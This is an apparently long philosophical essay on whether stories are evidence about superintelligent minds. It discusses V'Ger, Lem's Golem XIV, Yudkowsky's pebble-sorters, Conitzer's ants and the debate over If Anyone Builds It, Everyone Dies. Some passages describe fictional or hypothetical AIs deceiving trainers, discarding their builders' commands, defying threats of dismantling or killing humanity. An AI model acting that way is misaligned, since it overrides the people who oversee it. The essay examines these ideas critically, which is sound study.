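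In the election study, participants with HSAM could recall the facts of their lives in great detail, but they were no better than anyone else at remembering how strongly they had felt. So even people can remember events very well without remembering equally well how much those events mattered at the time. A machine that had only read about such feelings would have even less basis for knowing how strong they were.

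### Williams and Fischer on endless life

Studies of human memory cover at most eighty years. For longer periods we have only thought experiments. The philosopher Bernard Williams based the most influential one on a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, drank an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for three centuries. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and in the end she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

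In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Williams argues that Elina's boredom is no accident. People have what he calls categorical desires, which give them a reason to go on living, unlike desires that depend on their being alive anyway. Wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up can be a categorical desire. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to a woman of that character and matter to her will eventually have happened. If her character changes enough for new things to interest her, it is doubtful whether that future would give her what she wanted when she hoped to live on. Either way, she has no good reason to want to live forever.

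John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that Williams overlooks pleasures people can repeat. People may want some pleasures only once, such as climbing a mountain to prove to themselves that they can. But good food, music, sex and prayer can stay rewarding if a person spaces them out and mixes them with other things. Fischer also thinks Williams holds immortal lives to a higher standard than mortal ones. Ordinary lives have dull stretches and are still worth living, and people stay interested in their own futures even as their characters change over the years.

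Gorman reads Williams in a way that avoids the charge of a double standard, but concludes that even the best version of the argument supports only the weaker claim that some people with special psychological features might be able to enjoy living forever, though nobody has good reason to expect to be one of them. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) holds that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. This seems right, because all the evidence about what people find tedious comes from lives of ordinary length.

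Perfect recall might make Elina's situation worse. Rereading a detective story after twenty years is enjoyable partly because the reader has forgotten who did it. But someone who remembers every meal she has eaten can still get hungry, so perfect recall would not spoil all of Fischer's repeatable pleasures.

Both philosophers are discussing creatures that can get tired of things. The sand counter has no desire that repetition wears out. Its ten-thousandth cove adds as much to the count as its first, and remembering the other 9,999 doesn't make the next one worth less to it. With endless time, it will eventually finish counting. If it is then 99 percent sure that its total is correct, it can count again and become 99.9 percent sure, and it might keep checking for as long as the beach exists. If it ever became certain, all its options would be tied, and it might switch itself off or act at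 random. It would then stop because it had finished the job, whereas Elina stops because nothing she could do interests her any longer.

### Whether a machine would get bored

Andreas Elpidorou, a philosopher who studies boredom, expects that advanced machines probably would get tired of things. In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, he bases his case on two premises:

1. Smarter and more autonomous machines are likely to be capable of boredom.
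2. If they are autonomous, what we know about bored people should make us worry about what bored machines would do.

Elpidorou supports the first premise with the theory that boredom is a function. It alerts an agent when its situation doesn't meet its expectations for engagement, and it moves the agent to do something else. On this theory, anything that performs the function is bored, whatever it is made of. He adds that autonomous learners need the function, because without it they might learn the same fact over and over or sit idle without a plan. AI researchers have argued for the same reason that a boredom module might be necessary, and some have tried to build one.

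Elpidorou supports the second premise by pointing out that bored people have set forests on fire, stolen a tank and given themselves electric shocks. A superintelligence would soon need more stimulation than its surroundings could offer, so people might have to entertain it as well as confine it. He thinks it would be foolish to ignore the possibility that machines will be bored, though he doesn't claim that they necessarily will be.

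The first premise is plausible if boredom means only this function, since a learning system that never tried anything new would often do badly. But defining boredom narrowly enough to fit machines weakens the support for the second premise. A person who sets a forest on fire because he is bored also has a human body, human impulses and perhaps a grudge. If a machine shares with him only a signal that prompts it to try something new, we can't infer from his behavior what it will do.

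An engineer can also design the alarm to serve the machine's goal. Suppose the sand counter has 100 hours left before the monsoon and sifts 10 buckets an hour, so it would finish 1,000 buckets. It could spend 5 hours trying other methods, during which it would count nothing. There is a 20 percent chance that it would find a method that does 15 buckets an hour, and otherwise it would go back to the old one. Experimenting would give it 0.2 × 95 × 15 + 0.8 × 95 × 10 = 1,045 buckets on average, which is better than 1,000. With only 10 hours left, the same experiment would give it 0.2 × 5 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 × 10 = 55 buckets on average instead of 100, so the counter should keep its current method. A good designer would therefore make the counter try new methods early on and stop experimenting near the end. An observer might say that the counter got bored with its old method, even though its goal stayed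 the same throughout.

The alarm could be badly tuned. A designer might also make novelty a final goal, or a machine might come to want novelty for its own sake during training. Such a machine could get tired of counting sand, and perfect recall would speed this up because fewer things would be new to it. Williams's argument might then apply to it, and Elpidorou would be right to worry.

But boredom would only push the machine away from what it was doing. Elpidorou himself says that the push is neither good nor bad, and a machine that wanted novelty would rank activities by how new they were to it, not by whether they were worthwhile. If it was bored with counting sand and had never played the cello or set fire to palm trees, either one could relieve its boredom equally well.

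## How a story can serve as an argument

Nobody has met a machine that grew tired of its task, or an emperor as consistent as Gibbard's Caligula, so people who argue about such minds have to invent them, as novelists and screenwriters do. An invented case can still give us a good reason to believe something, but how much its inventor has to get right depends on what the case is meant to show.

### Four uses

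A short story could have the sand counter spend the monsoon reading moral philosophy, understand all of it, and go back to the beach when the rain stops.

A philosopher might tell this story to show that such a machine is *possible*. The story then has to be free of contradictions, but it doesn't have to be likely. She should also say what kind of possibility she means, because people may be unable to build a machine even if its description contains no contradiction.

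She might tell it as a *counterexample* to the claim that every mind that understands morality acts on it. One exception would refute that claim, but only if the machine is possible and really does understand morality without acting on it. Her opponents will probably deny one of these conditions, just as strong internalists deny that the amoralist professor sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. The story also doesn't count against the weaker claim that minds that understand morality *usually* act on it.

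She might only want to *illustrate* the orthogonality thesis, which is hard to picture in the abstract. An illustration has to match the structure of the claim, but the events in it can be impossible. Aesop's fable of the sour grapes works even though foxes can't talk. However, an illustration gives a listener who doubts the thesis no new reason to accept it.

Or she might tell the story as a *forecast* of what a real machine would do. The story then has to be likely as well as possible, so she needs to be right about how engineers would build the machine, what it would learn and who could switch it off. Readers who accept that the counter is possible can easily come away expecting to meet one, a mistake known as generalizing from fictional evidence.

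### Whether people learn from fiction

In *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014), Catherine Elgin compares fiction to laboratory work. An experimenter removes most of what happens in nature so that one factor stands out, and a novelist does something similar by choosing what to include. Elgin calls the result exemplification. A paint sample both has a color and draws attention to it, and a jealous character can do the same for jealousy. Readers may then notice jealousy in people they know.

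Tamar Gendler argues that thinking about a particular imagined case can change our beliefs even though it gives us no new data. In an example she takes from Galileo, we suppose that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and we tie a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, but the pair weighs more than either, so it should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone. We can see that something is wrong without dropping anything. John Norton replies that this is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. Even if Gendler is right that the picture helps persuade us, we can check the reasoning by writing down the premises, and we can do the same for science fiction.

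In *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015), Johan De Smedt and Helen De Cruz argue that science fiction and fantasy help readers appreciate the consequences of an idea better than philosophers' short thought experiments do, because the stories are longer, more emotionally engaging and include apparently irrelevant details. Street likewise thinks her coherent eccentrics seem absurd because they are described so briefly. A novel about the sand counter could describe the rest of its life.

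Gregory Currie is more skeptical in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He thinks those who say we learn from fiction have offered too little evidence for it, though he doesn't deny that it sometimes happens. Readers can pick up false beliefs as well as true ones from a novel, and a false belief may come with the same feeling of insight.

Readers can at least compare a novel about jealousy with jealous people they have met. They can't do this with a novel about a superintelligence, so Currie's doubts are especially serious for stories that people use as forecasts. His doubts matter less when someone uses a story to show that a kind of mind is possible, because a reader can look for contradictions by reasoning alone, though these can be hard to find.

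### From imaginable to possible

Hume held that nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible. He wrote that we can form the idea of a golden mountain and conclude from this that one could exist. But we often imagine only part of something and think we have imagined the whole.

For example, a story could describe a village barber who shaves all the men in the village who don't shave themselves, and no one else. The story seems possible until we ask whether he shaves himself. If he does, he is shaving a man who shaves himself, which the story rules out. If he doesn't, he is one of the men he is supposed to shave. So there can't be such a barber.

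Storytellers can also assert something impossible. In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), Gendler tells a mock Bible story in which God, angry with mathematicians, decrees that 12 will no longer be the sum of two primes. Readers can follow the plot even though 12 must be the sum of the primes 5 and 7.

The story of a machine that decides its only goal is pointless leaves something out, as does the story of the barber who shaves all and only the men who don't shave themselves. We imagine the robot putting down its tools, but not what else it would have to want in order to be disappointed. We can make the story consistent by giving the robot a second goal or a fault in its wiring, but then it is no longer about a working robot with only one goal.

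The story of the counter that reads philosophy and goes on counting could have a gap too. A follower of Korsgaard might say that we have imagined a device moving sand about and merely called it an agent. We can test this by adding details, such as how the counter plans and corrects its mistakes, and checking whether anything conflicts. If nothing does, we have some reason to think the counter is possible, though there might be a conflict in a detail nobody has thought of.

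### V'Ger

The probe in *Star Trek: The Motion Picture*, which calls itself V'Ger, seems to support the view that knowledge and logic are not enough to live on. As an argument, its story has four premises:

1. V'Ger is purely logical and has learned everything that can be learned.
2. It still asks whether there is anything more.
3. Nothing it knows answers the question.
4. A human being can give it what it is missing.

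The conclusion is that even a purely logical mind that knew everything would need something human.

These premises are hard to reconcile. If V'Ger's question has an answer, then V'Ger hasn't learned everything, and if it has no answer, no human can provide one. Dr. McCoy comes close to this objection when he asks, in the dialogue that Shmoop quotes, "What more is there than the universe, Spock?" The film avoids the contradiction by having a human give V'Ger something other than information. Kirk thinks V'Ger's new sense of purpose comes from "our own human weaknesses" and the drive to overcome them. But then V'Ger's problem was a wish that knowledge couldn't satisfy, and its being logical doesn't explain that wish.

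V'Ger's original task doesn't explain its emptiness either. V'Ger had to collect information and deliver it, and it hasn't delivered it when it reaches Earth, so a machine that took its instructions literally would still have work to do.

V'Ger's emptiness makes more sense as part of Spock's story. According to *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2017), Spock begins the film on Vulcan, undergoing a ritual that purges all emotion. In V'Ger he meets a mind that already has the pure logic he was hoping for. Shmoop treats his revulsion as a big shift in his character. That shift depends on V'Ger being miserable. If it had been content, Spock might have gone home and finished the ritual.

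If the story is consistent, it refutes the claim that unlimited knowledge would satisfy any mind. It can't show that every purely logical mind would feel as V'Ger does, because it is only one case and its writers chose how V'Ger would feel.

### Golem XIV

The machine in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) abandons its purpose without distress. In the book, the United States spends $276 billion on supercomputers to direct its wars. One of them, GOLEM XII, refuses to work with a general after assessing his IQ. Its successor, GOLEM XIV, tells a meeting of military experts that it has no interest in American supremacy, and doesn't give way when they threaten to dismantle it. Another machine says that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones, which concern what exists. GOLEM XIV ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on evolution and the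 future of humanity until one day it stops speaking.

The argument in the book is roughly this:

1. The builders gave Golem freedom of thought, along with fixed commands to obey and to serve the national interest.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine can question every value that its builders gave it.
3. If it finds no good reason for a value, it drops that value.
4. Understanding existence is more worthwhile than winning wars, and a superior mind would see this.

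The conclusion is that a war machine becomes a philosopher if its builders make it intelligent enough.

A professor in the book uses the term "axiological threshold" for the point at which a machine can question everything (axiology is the study of value). But being able to question a command is different from dropping it, and Lem's story gives no reason why one should lead to the other. The narrator compares the built-in commands to human urges, such as the sexual urge, which people can't destroy by an act of will. Yet Golem destroys its commands that way.

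It is also unclear why Golem's curiosity survives. Curiosity is the one trait it shares with people, and if the threshold puts every value in doubt, curiosity should be in doubt too. A machine that questioned everything except its love of military strategy would fit the second premise equally well. That machine would make a less interesting book, though, and Lem wanted a character to give the lectures.

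In a comment on his official website, Lem says that the views in Golem's lectures are generally his own, expressed with more emphasis and pathos, and he compares the book to a magnifying projector. Unlike Golem, though, he doesn't consider human emotions and the principles of the Gospels redundant. We should therefore judge Golem's account of evolution as an argument by Lem, without giving it extra weight because he assigned it to a superintelligence.

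Lem also says that while writing he came to think a brain can be separated from a personality. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* reprints the book's instructions to visitors, which warn that Golem has no personality or character in any sense we would intuitively understand, though it may behave as if it did. This claim about what is possible is more interesting than the plot, but Lem had trouble keeping to it. He calls himself a misanthrope, though less of one than Golem, which gives Golem a character trait.

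### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky wrote the parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* in 2008 to argue against a view he had once held, that a superintelligence would find out what is right and do it. The creatures in it care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They can't say what makes a size correct, but the reader can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers. An ancient leader called Biko made a heap of 91, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against it (91 = 7 × 13). Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19 (103 × 19 = 1,957).

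The pebble-sorters are about to build an AI. A few skeptics warn that it might prefer heaps of 8. Most others find this absurd, because smarter creatures have always made better heaps. Fish make none, and the pebble-sorters' nearest animal relatives make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally a stupid heap of 9. They think that even if Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91, it would have seen its mistake once it was smart enough and switched to 101 or 103.

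Yudkowsky's own argument is about people who reason in this way:

1. The pebble-sorters infer from the history of heaps that any sufficiently intelligent mind would make correct ones.
2. They are wrong, because a mind can know which heaps are correct and not care.
3. People who expect any superintelligence to be moral make the same inference.

The conclusion is that their inference is no better, unless morality differs from heaps in some way that matters.

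The evidence for the second premise comes from the story's real readers, so Yudkowsky had to invent only a value that they don't share. Anyone who knows that 91 is 7 × 13 can see what was wrong with Biko's heap without wanting to scatter it. An online commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* made this point by asking another reader, who could tell that 8 was incorrect, whether he now planned to devote his life to pebbles.

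Yudkowsky's choice of value also determines how readers react to the third premise. One reader called the story a bit of a straw man, since the pebble-sorters don't try to give a reason for what they do, while serious moral thinkers do. Another thought that human moral disagreement goes deeper, because all the pebble-sorters favor primes without knowing it and only need better arithmetic. A moral realist could add that agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it, while a composite number gives nobody a reason to do anything. If Yudkowsky had written about creatures who cared only about relieving pain, fewer readers would have laughed at their hope that a superior mind would agree with them. The parable gives realists reason to explain how morality differs from sorting pebbles into heaps, but it can't show that they have no explanation.

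Some readers also doubted the story itself. One found it odd that creatures who could build computers had never noticed prime numbers. Another replied that this was like complaining that the trolley problem is implausible, which is right as long as the story serves only as a comparison. *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?*, a short forum question from 2026, suggests that sentient beings may be unable to have any fixed final goal except valuing itself. It offers little support for this claim, but the claim would matter to anyone using the pebble-sorters to prove that such creatures could exist.

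Readers didn't agree on the moral either. One concluded that it is dangerous for people building AI to believe in objective morality. Another thought the story favored the relativists. A third, comparing us to Neanderthals, proposed building a superintelligence as quickly as possible and accepting that it might replace us. All three read the same text, so each must have added premises of their own.

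Readers discussed what would happen if pebble-sorters came to understand primes. One guessed that many would feel life no longer had any point. Another expected them to be delighted, because they could calculate which heaps were correct and stop fighting about it. The answer depends on what they want, since understanding primes would give them more correct heaps but end the search, which some might have come to love.

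### Other machines, other endings

V'Ger learns everything and is unhappy. Golem loses interest in its orders and enjoys thinking about other things. If Yudkowsky is right, Biko's imagined AI would go on making heaps of 91.

Other writers have imagined more outcomes. Horgan (2026), in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, describes Iain Banks's novel *Excession* (1996), in which superintelligent spaceships use their own mathematics to explore an infinity of imaginary worlds. In the film *Her*, a chatbot outgrows the man who loves her and leaves him. Horgan's earlier Scientific American column, *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, lists power, freedom and love as the usual answers in films, and asks what a machine would want once it had all three. The physicist Freeman Dyson guessed that a mind filling the universe would seek knowledge forever. The novelist Olaf Stapledon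 thought it would be an artist whose works were whole universes. Horgan, who once became such a mind during a drug trip, expects it to go mad trying to explain why anything exists, though he says he could be wrong because he was on drugs at the time.

The physicist imagined a scientist, the novelist imagined an artist, and Horgan, who wrote *The End of Science*, imagined a scientist who gets stuck. These can all be true as claims about what is possible, because different minds may do different things, whereas we would have to ask which to believe if they were reports of real machines. If even two of the outcomes are possible for a purely logical mind, then being purely logical doesn't determine which one happens.

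### Conitzer's ants

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, has an unusual reason for arguing by story. He asks whether people could give sensible instructions to an AI that was as far above us as we are above ants. Such an AI would have options that no human could think of, so Conitzer can't give an example of one. Instead he imagines that ants have somehow gotten humans to serve them, and that the humans do what matters by the ants' own concepts. We can then see the options that the ants are missing. He writes seven short memoirs by such humans, each serving the ants under a different arrangement.

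| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | Disease kills many ants, and the humans have no science to fight it |
| Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| The same tasks as before, with freedom to study in their spare time | They identify a deadly fungus, but many colonies collapse |
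| Give information, without acting directly | They can report where food is but can't explain infection |
| Act on their science, but only in ways the ants would recognize | They redirect infected ants but can't use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A divided council has spaceships built to carry ants at nearly the speed of light |

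Each memoir is a counterexample to the claim that a particular arrangement would serve the ants well. The counterexample doesn't depend on how humans who had never developed science learned to write memoirs. Conitzer tells readers not to worry about such details, but he asks them to correct any that would change what a scenario implies. He also admits that he may have missed an arrangement that works, so the seven failed arrangements can make us more pessimistic, but they don't prove that no arrangement would work.

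In the usual story about paperclips, readers can see the disaster coming and blame it on careless programmers. The farming memoir offers a useful contrast because the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterward.

All this depends on the gap between us and the machine being as wide as the gap between ants and us. Ants can't follow an explanation, but people with enough help might come to understand most of what a superintelligence was considering. Conitzer doubts this, pointing out that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century of work. But they use it successfully, so the example could support either side. The memoirs can't settle the matter, because Conitzer assumes the gap in order to write them.

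The humans in the memoirs are as capable as we are, and none of them asks whether serving ants is worth doing. Conitzer assumes their loyalty from the start and says that whether an AI would want to follow instructions is a separate issue, so their behavior is not evidence that a superior mind would stay loyal to an inferior one.

### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that AI built with anything like present methods would have very different goals from ours and would kill everyone once it was powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book uses stories in place of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

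They report that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that one of the book's three parts is entirely a story about an AI called Sable. The chapter explaining why an AI would have alien goals includes about 800 words of conversation between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink. They say it includes almost no research on real systems. They also complain that the theory makes no predictions we could check before it is too late, so nothing we observe could count against it.

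In the comments below the essay, one reader replied that some arguments about AI have to be logical rather than empirical. If we can describe a way for an AI to deceive its trainers that present systems aren't capable enough to use, we can't expect to observe it yet. We would still have a reason to worry about more capable systems. The reader added that when researchers do produce such behavior in an experiment, people dismiss the setup as artificial, even though it was only meant to show that the behavior is plausible.

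The reader is right that an argument can be valid without data. If an AI wants something incompatible with human survival and nobody can stop it, then humans won't survive. But we need some reason to believe the premises, and stories about Mink can't give us one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which don't store what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think this makes the result of training much easier to predict. Whether they are right depends on what training does to real networks.

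The reader's reply also supports a weaker conclusion than the book's. Describing how an AI might deceive its trainers shows at most that this could happen. But Yudkowsky and Soares make a very confident forecast, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own." If we can't observe the danger in present systems, they can't justify so much confidence either. For the same reason, their good behavior would be only weak evidence that more capable systems will be safe.

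The book's parable about dragons raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if you tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how fast they grew up, because once grown they would roast you. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether raising them slowly would help. This misses the point, because the dragons only have to resemble AI in one respect, that nothing you learn from the young ones helps you with the adults. Barnett and colleagues make a better objection to the resemblance itself, which is that developers have made language models much easier to control by releasing them, finding problems and correcting those problems in the next version.

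One story used as an argument is about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, we shouldn't take the second possibility seriously. The story is persuasive because we know from experience that coworkers almost never poison anyone. Millions of people now have similar experience of chatbots, but nobody has any experience of a superintelligence, so we don't know how often one that seemed generous would actually be generous.

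## Why a story is weak evidence about real minds

Nearly everyone has seen a superintelligence in a film, and people easily treat the film as if it were experience. Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* why this is a mistake, even for people who know the film is invented.

### A film is not a case history

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first brought up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some defended these as useful examples, but he answers that *The Matrix* didn't happen, so it isn't an example of anything.

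The people he has in mind don't believe the films. Nobody who had watched *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997. But if he said, "Suppose we build a very smart AI," they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, just as someone might ask about a real war on another planet or in a fourteenth-century Italian city. The movie, he writes, "is not believed, but it is available." Adding that it's only a story doesn't help, because nobody believed the film to begin with and it is still the first case that comes to mind.

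Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a fictional character as evidence. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that neither the character nor the hardware existed. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's own best forecast.

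Films also influence which questions people ask. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, a question that left out every future nobody had filmed. Someone who asks whether a superintelligence would despair like the butter robot or join with us like V'Ger leaves out the machine that goes on counting sand.

### How far one story should move a belief

Vinge's choice does carry a little information if his forecasts are any good. How much a story should change our minds depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often people would write the story if it were true to life, divided by how often they would write it if it weren't. To update our belief that the story is true to life, we multiply its odds by this ratio.

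Suppose we want to know whether real machines of a certain kind would have a crisis of meaning. If writers would produce stories about such crises equally often either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the stories should not change our belief. This is probably close to the truth, because no writer has met such a machine. A writer could still be right by reasoning well about minds, but then we can examine the reasoning.

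Suppose instead that 33 percent of stories about logical machines would include a crisis if real machines would have one, and 30 percent would include one even if real machines wouldn't. The ratio is 0.33/0.30 = 1.1. Someone who at first thought a real crisis was 20 percent likely had odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After reading a story with a crisis, their odds are 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.275, which is a probability of 0.275/1.275, or about 21.6 percent.

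Watching a real machine could change the belief much more. Suppose engineers run a test that would produce a crisis 90 percent of the time if machines of this kind were prone to one, and 10 percent of the time if they weren't. If they see a crisis, the ratio is 9, and the same 20 percent belief rises to about 69 percent.

Many stories about machines in crisis provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Writers read the same novels and watch the same films, and a screenwriter who borrows the idea of a despairing robot from an earlier film adds almost no new evidence. If ten stories were independent and had a ratio of 1.1 each, their combined ratio would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which would raise the belief from 20 to about 39 percent. Stories that borrow from each other would raise it less.

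A story also has to be specific. Yudkowsky makes fun of this with a hero who carries a weapon aboard an alien spacecraft. The weapon is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent. A novelist has to pick one weapon, even with no idea which is most likely.

A film might show the sand counter becoming conscious, outlasting the ministry that built it, reading Tolstoy, despairing on the last beach and learning to love life from a fisherman's daughter. If the plot depends on ten details like these, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With fifteen details, it falls to about 4 percent. Extra details help an audience picture the counter's crisis, but they make the film less likely to be right as a forecast.

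If the details make one another more likely, the chance that all of them are true is higher than 11 percent, but never higher than that of the least likely detail. A broader claim doesn't need all the details. "The counter will stop" can come true without the fisherman's daughter, so it may be much more likely than the film's whole story. But then the film's other details don't support the claim, however moving they are.

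Yudkowsky describes the same problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one object from about a million. He treats the future in *The Matrix* as a claim that would take 100 bits to establish. Someone who starts by asking whether that future will happen has skipped the 98 or so bits needed to get it onto a list of four possibilities. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but he is right that most of the work in forecasting is deciding which possibilities deserve to be on the list, and the existence of a film doesn't show that its future is one of them.

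### Why writers like a machine that longs for meaning

A likelihood ratio near 1 is plausible partly because writers have good reasons to invent a machine in crisis whatever real machines are like.

Plots need conflict. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe a narrative as a story that raises unanswered questions, presents unresolved conflicts or shows an unfinished activity. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, define it as requiring conflict and a resolution. A machine that counts sand without trouble gives a writer very little to work with. If it starts to doubt that sand is worth counting, the writer has a conflict without needing a second character.

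Audiences also need a character they can understand. Green and Brock quote the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who wrote that narrative deals in "human or human-like intention and action." Few people would watch a two-hour film about a mind that wanted nothing they recognized. Viewers recognize a wish for meaning because they have felt it themselves, and it lets them sympathize with a character that has no face. Even Lem, who wanted Golem to have no personality, gave it curiosity and a low opinion of people.

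Stories tend to end in ways that flatter human feeling. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that we don't see films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots. The story of the machine that longs for meaning gives humans a gentler victory, because the machine outdoes us at everything it was built for but turns out to lack something everyone in the audience already has. If it studied love and music, understood them completely and went back to its sand, viewers might leave feeling that their own way of life had been considered and rejected.

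These pressures don't produce the same plot every time. Golem has no use for human emotions, and many film machines simply try to kill everyone. But it is hard to build a film around a machine that works without doubts, harms nobody and never changes, and few people would recommend such a film to their friends. The stories we remember were selected by writers, studios and audiences, none of whom were checking whether a real machine would behave that way. So we would expect to know many stories about machines in crisis even if no machine ever had one. Such a crisis could still happen, but the number of stories is very weak evidence of whether it will.

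### What fiction does to readers' beliefs

Readers know that novelists make things up, so they might correct for it. Psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly by putting claims about the real world into fictional stories.

Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, gave students a story set either at their own school or at a different one. The stories contained weak and unsupported claims. The researchers expected students to examine these claims carefully only if they knew the setting. As expected, the story about the other school changed readers' beliefs, while the one about their own school did not. This would suggest that readers are likely to accept unsupported claims in stories about superintelligence, since nobody knows the setting. However, according to Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives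 Increase Over Time*, later experiments found that familiar settings gave no such protection.

Their own experiment had 81 participants in Cologne. Of these, 58 read a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters mention 16 supposed facts. Half were false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 participants read an unrelated story. Everyone then used a nine-point scale to rate their agreement with statements on the topics of those 16 claims, either right away or about two weeks later.

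False claims in the story lowered readers' agreement with the truth by 0.34 points in the group tested right away and by 0.61 points in the group tested two weeks later. True claims made no significant difference. Appel and Richter also report partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation due to other factors. For the difference between true and false claims, it was 0.07 in the first group and 0.28 in the second. They call the increase a *sleeper effect* and attribute it to readers remembering what they read but forgetting that it was fiction. The experiment didn't test this. It also used just one kidnapping story and compared different people at the two times, with only 29 in each group, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

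In three experiments, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, tested what people know rather than what they agree with. Participants read short stories containing information about the world and later took a general knowledge test. They used what they had read to answer the questions, even when it was wrong. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, call the effect robust and say it occurs even when the story contradicts well-known facts.

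Follow-up studies tested ways to protect readers from errors in stories. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories less. Stories written at a sixth-grade level, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, didn't help either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

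These studies concern single facts that a character mentions in passing. A belief that machines would long for meaning is more likely to come from the plot itself, and Green and Brock tested beliefs of that kind. In the first of four experiments, 97 undergraduates read a nine-page account in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Some read it as a newspaper report and others as a short story from a fiction magazine. Afterward they answered questions about how common such stabbings are and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have.

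The label made no significant difference to readers' beliefs or to how absorbed they were. Leaving out the 32 readers who misremembered the label or weren't sure of it hardly changed the results. The one difference that appeared was that people who thought the story was fiction considered violence *more* likely. A sample this small could miss a modest effect, but the later experiments, with 69, 274 and 258 participants, generally found no effect either.

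Absorption did make a difference. In the first experiment, the more absorbed half of the readers thought violence more common and favored stricter control of patients. Both differences were about 0.4 of a standard deviation, though the second was only marginally significant. Everyone in this experiment had read about the murder, so these differences between readers don't measure how much the story changed anyone's mind. To check whether absorbed readers might already have held these views, Green and Brock asked 50 people about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock used instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs moved closer to what people would think without the story's influence.

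Rahmani and colleagues combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio drama, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of the experiments, the comparison group received no message or an unrelated one. In the other 14, it received similar information without a story. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
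|---|---|---|
| Story against no message or an unrelated one, all outcomes | 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.332 |
| Beliefs only | 0.316 | 0.082 to 0.550 |
| Works made mainly to entertain | 0.241 | 0.084 to 0.399 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.322 | 0.188 to 0.455 |
| Field experiments | 0.112 | −0.080 to 0.303 |
| Story against similar information without a story | 0.231 | −0.133 to 0.595 |

An effect of 0.236 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 59th percentile of the comparison group. This modest effect may be even smaller outside the laboratory, since the interval for field experiments includes zero. It also isn't clear that stories persuade better than plain information. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that more people choose to watch them. Millions of people have seen *Star Trek*, for example, far more than will read a paper on the orthogonality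 thesis.

Most of these experiments were about health, prejudice and other everyday subjects, so we can't infer from them how much V'Ger has changed anyone's view of AI. They show that people can pick up a belief from a story they know is invented, and that a warning may not stop them. A belief acquired this way can still be true. Someone who first heard of machine despair from a cartoon needs a better reason to believe in it, and such a reason may exist.

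### When a story helps

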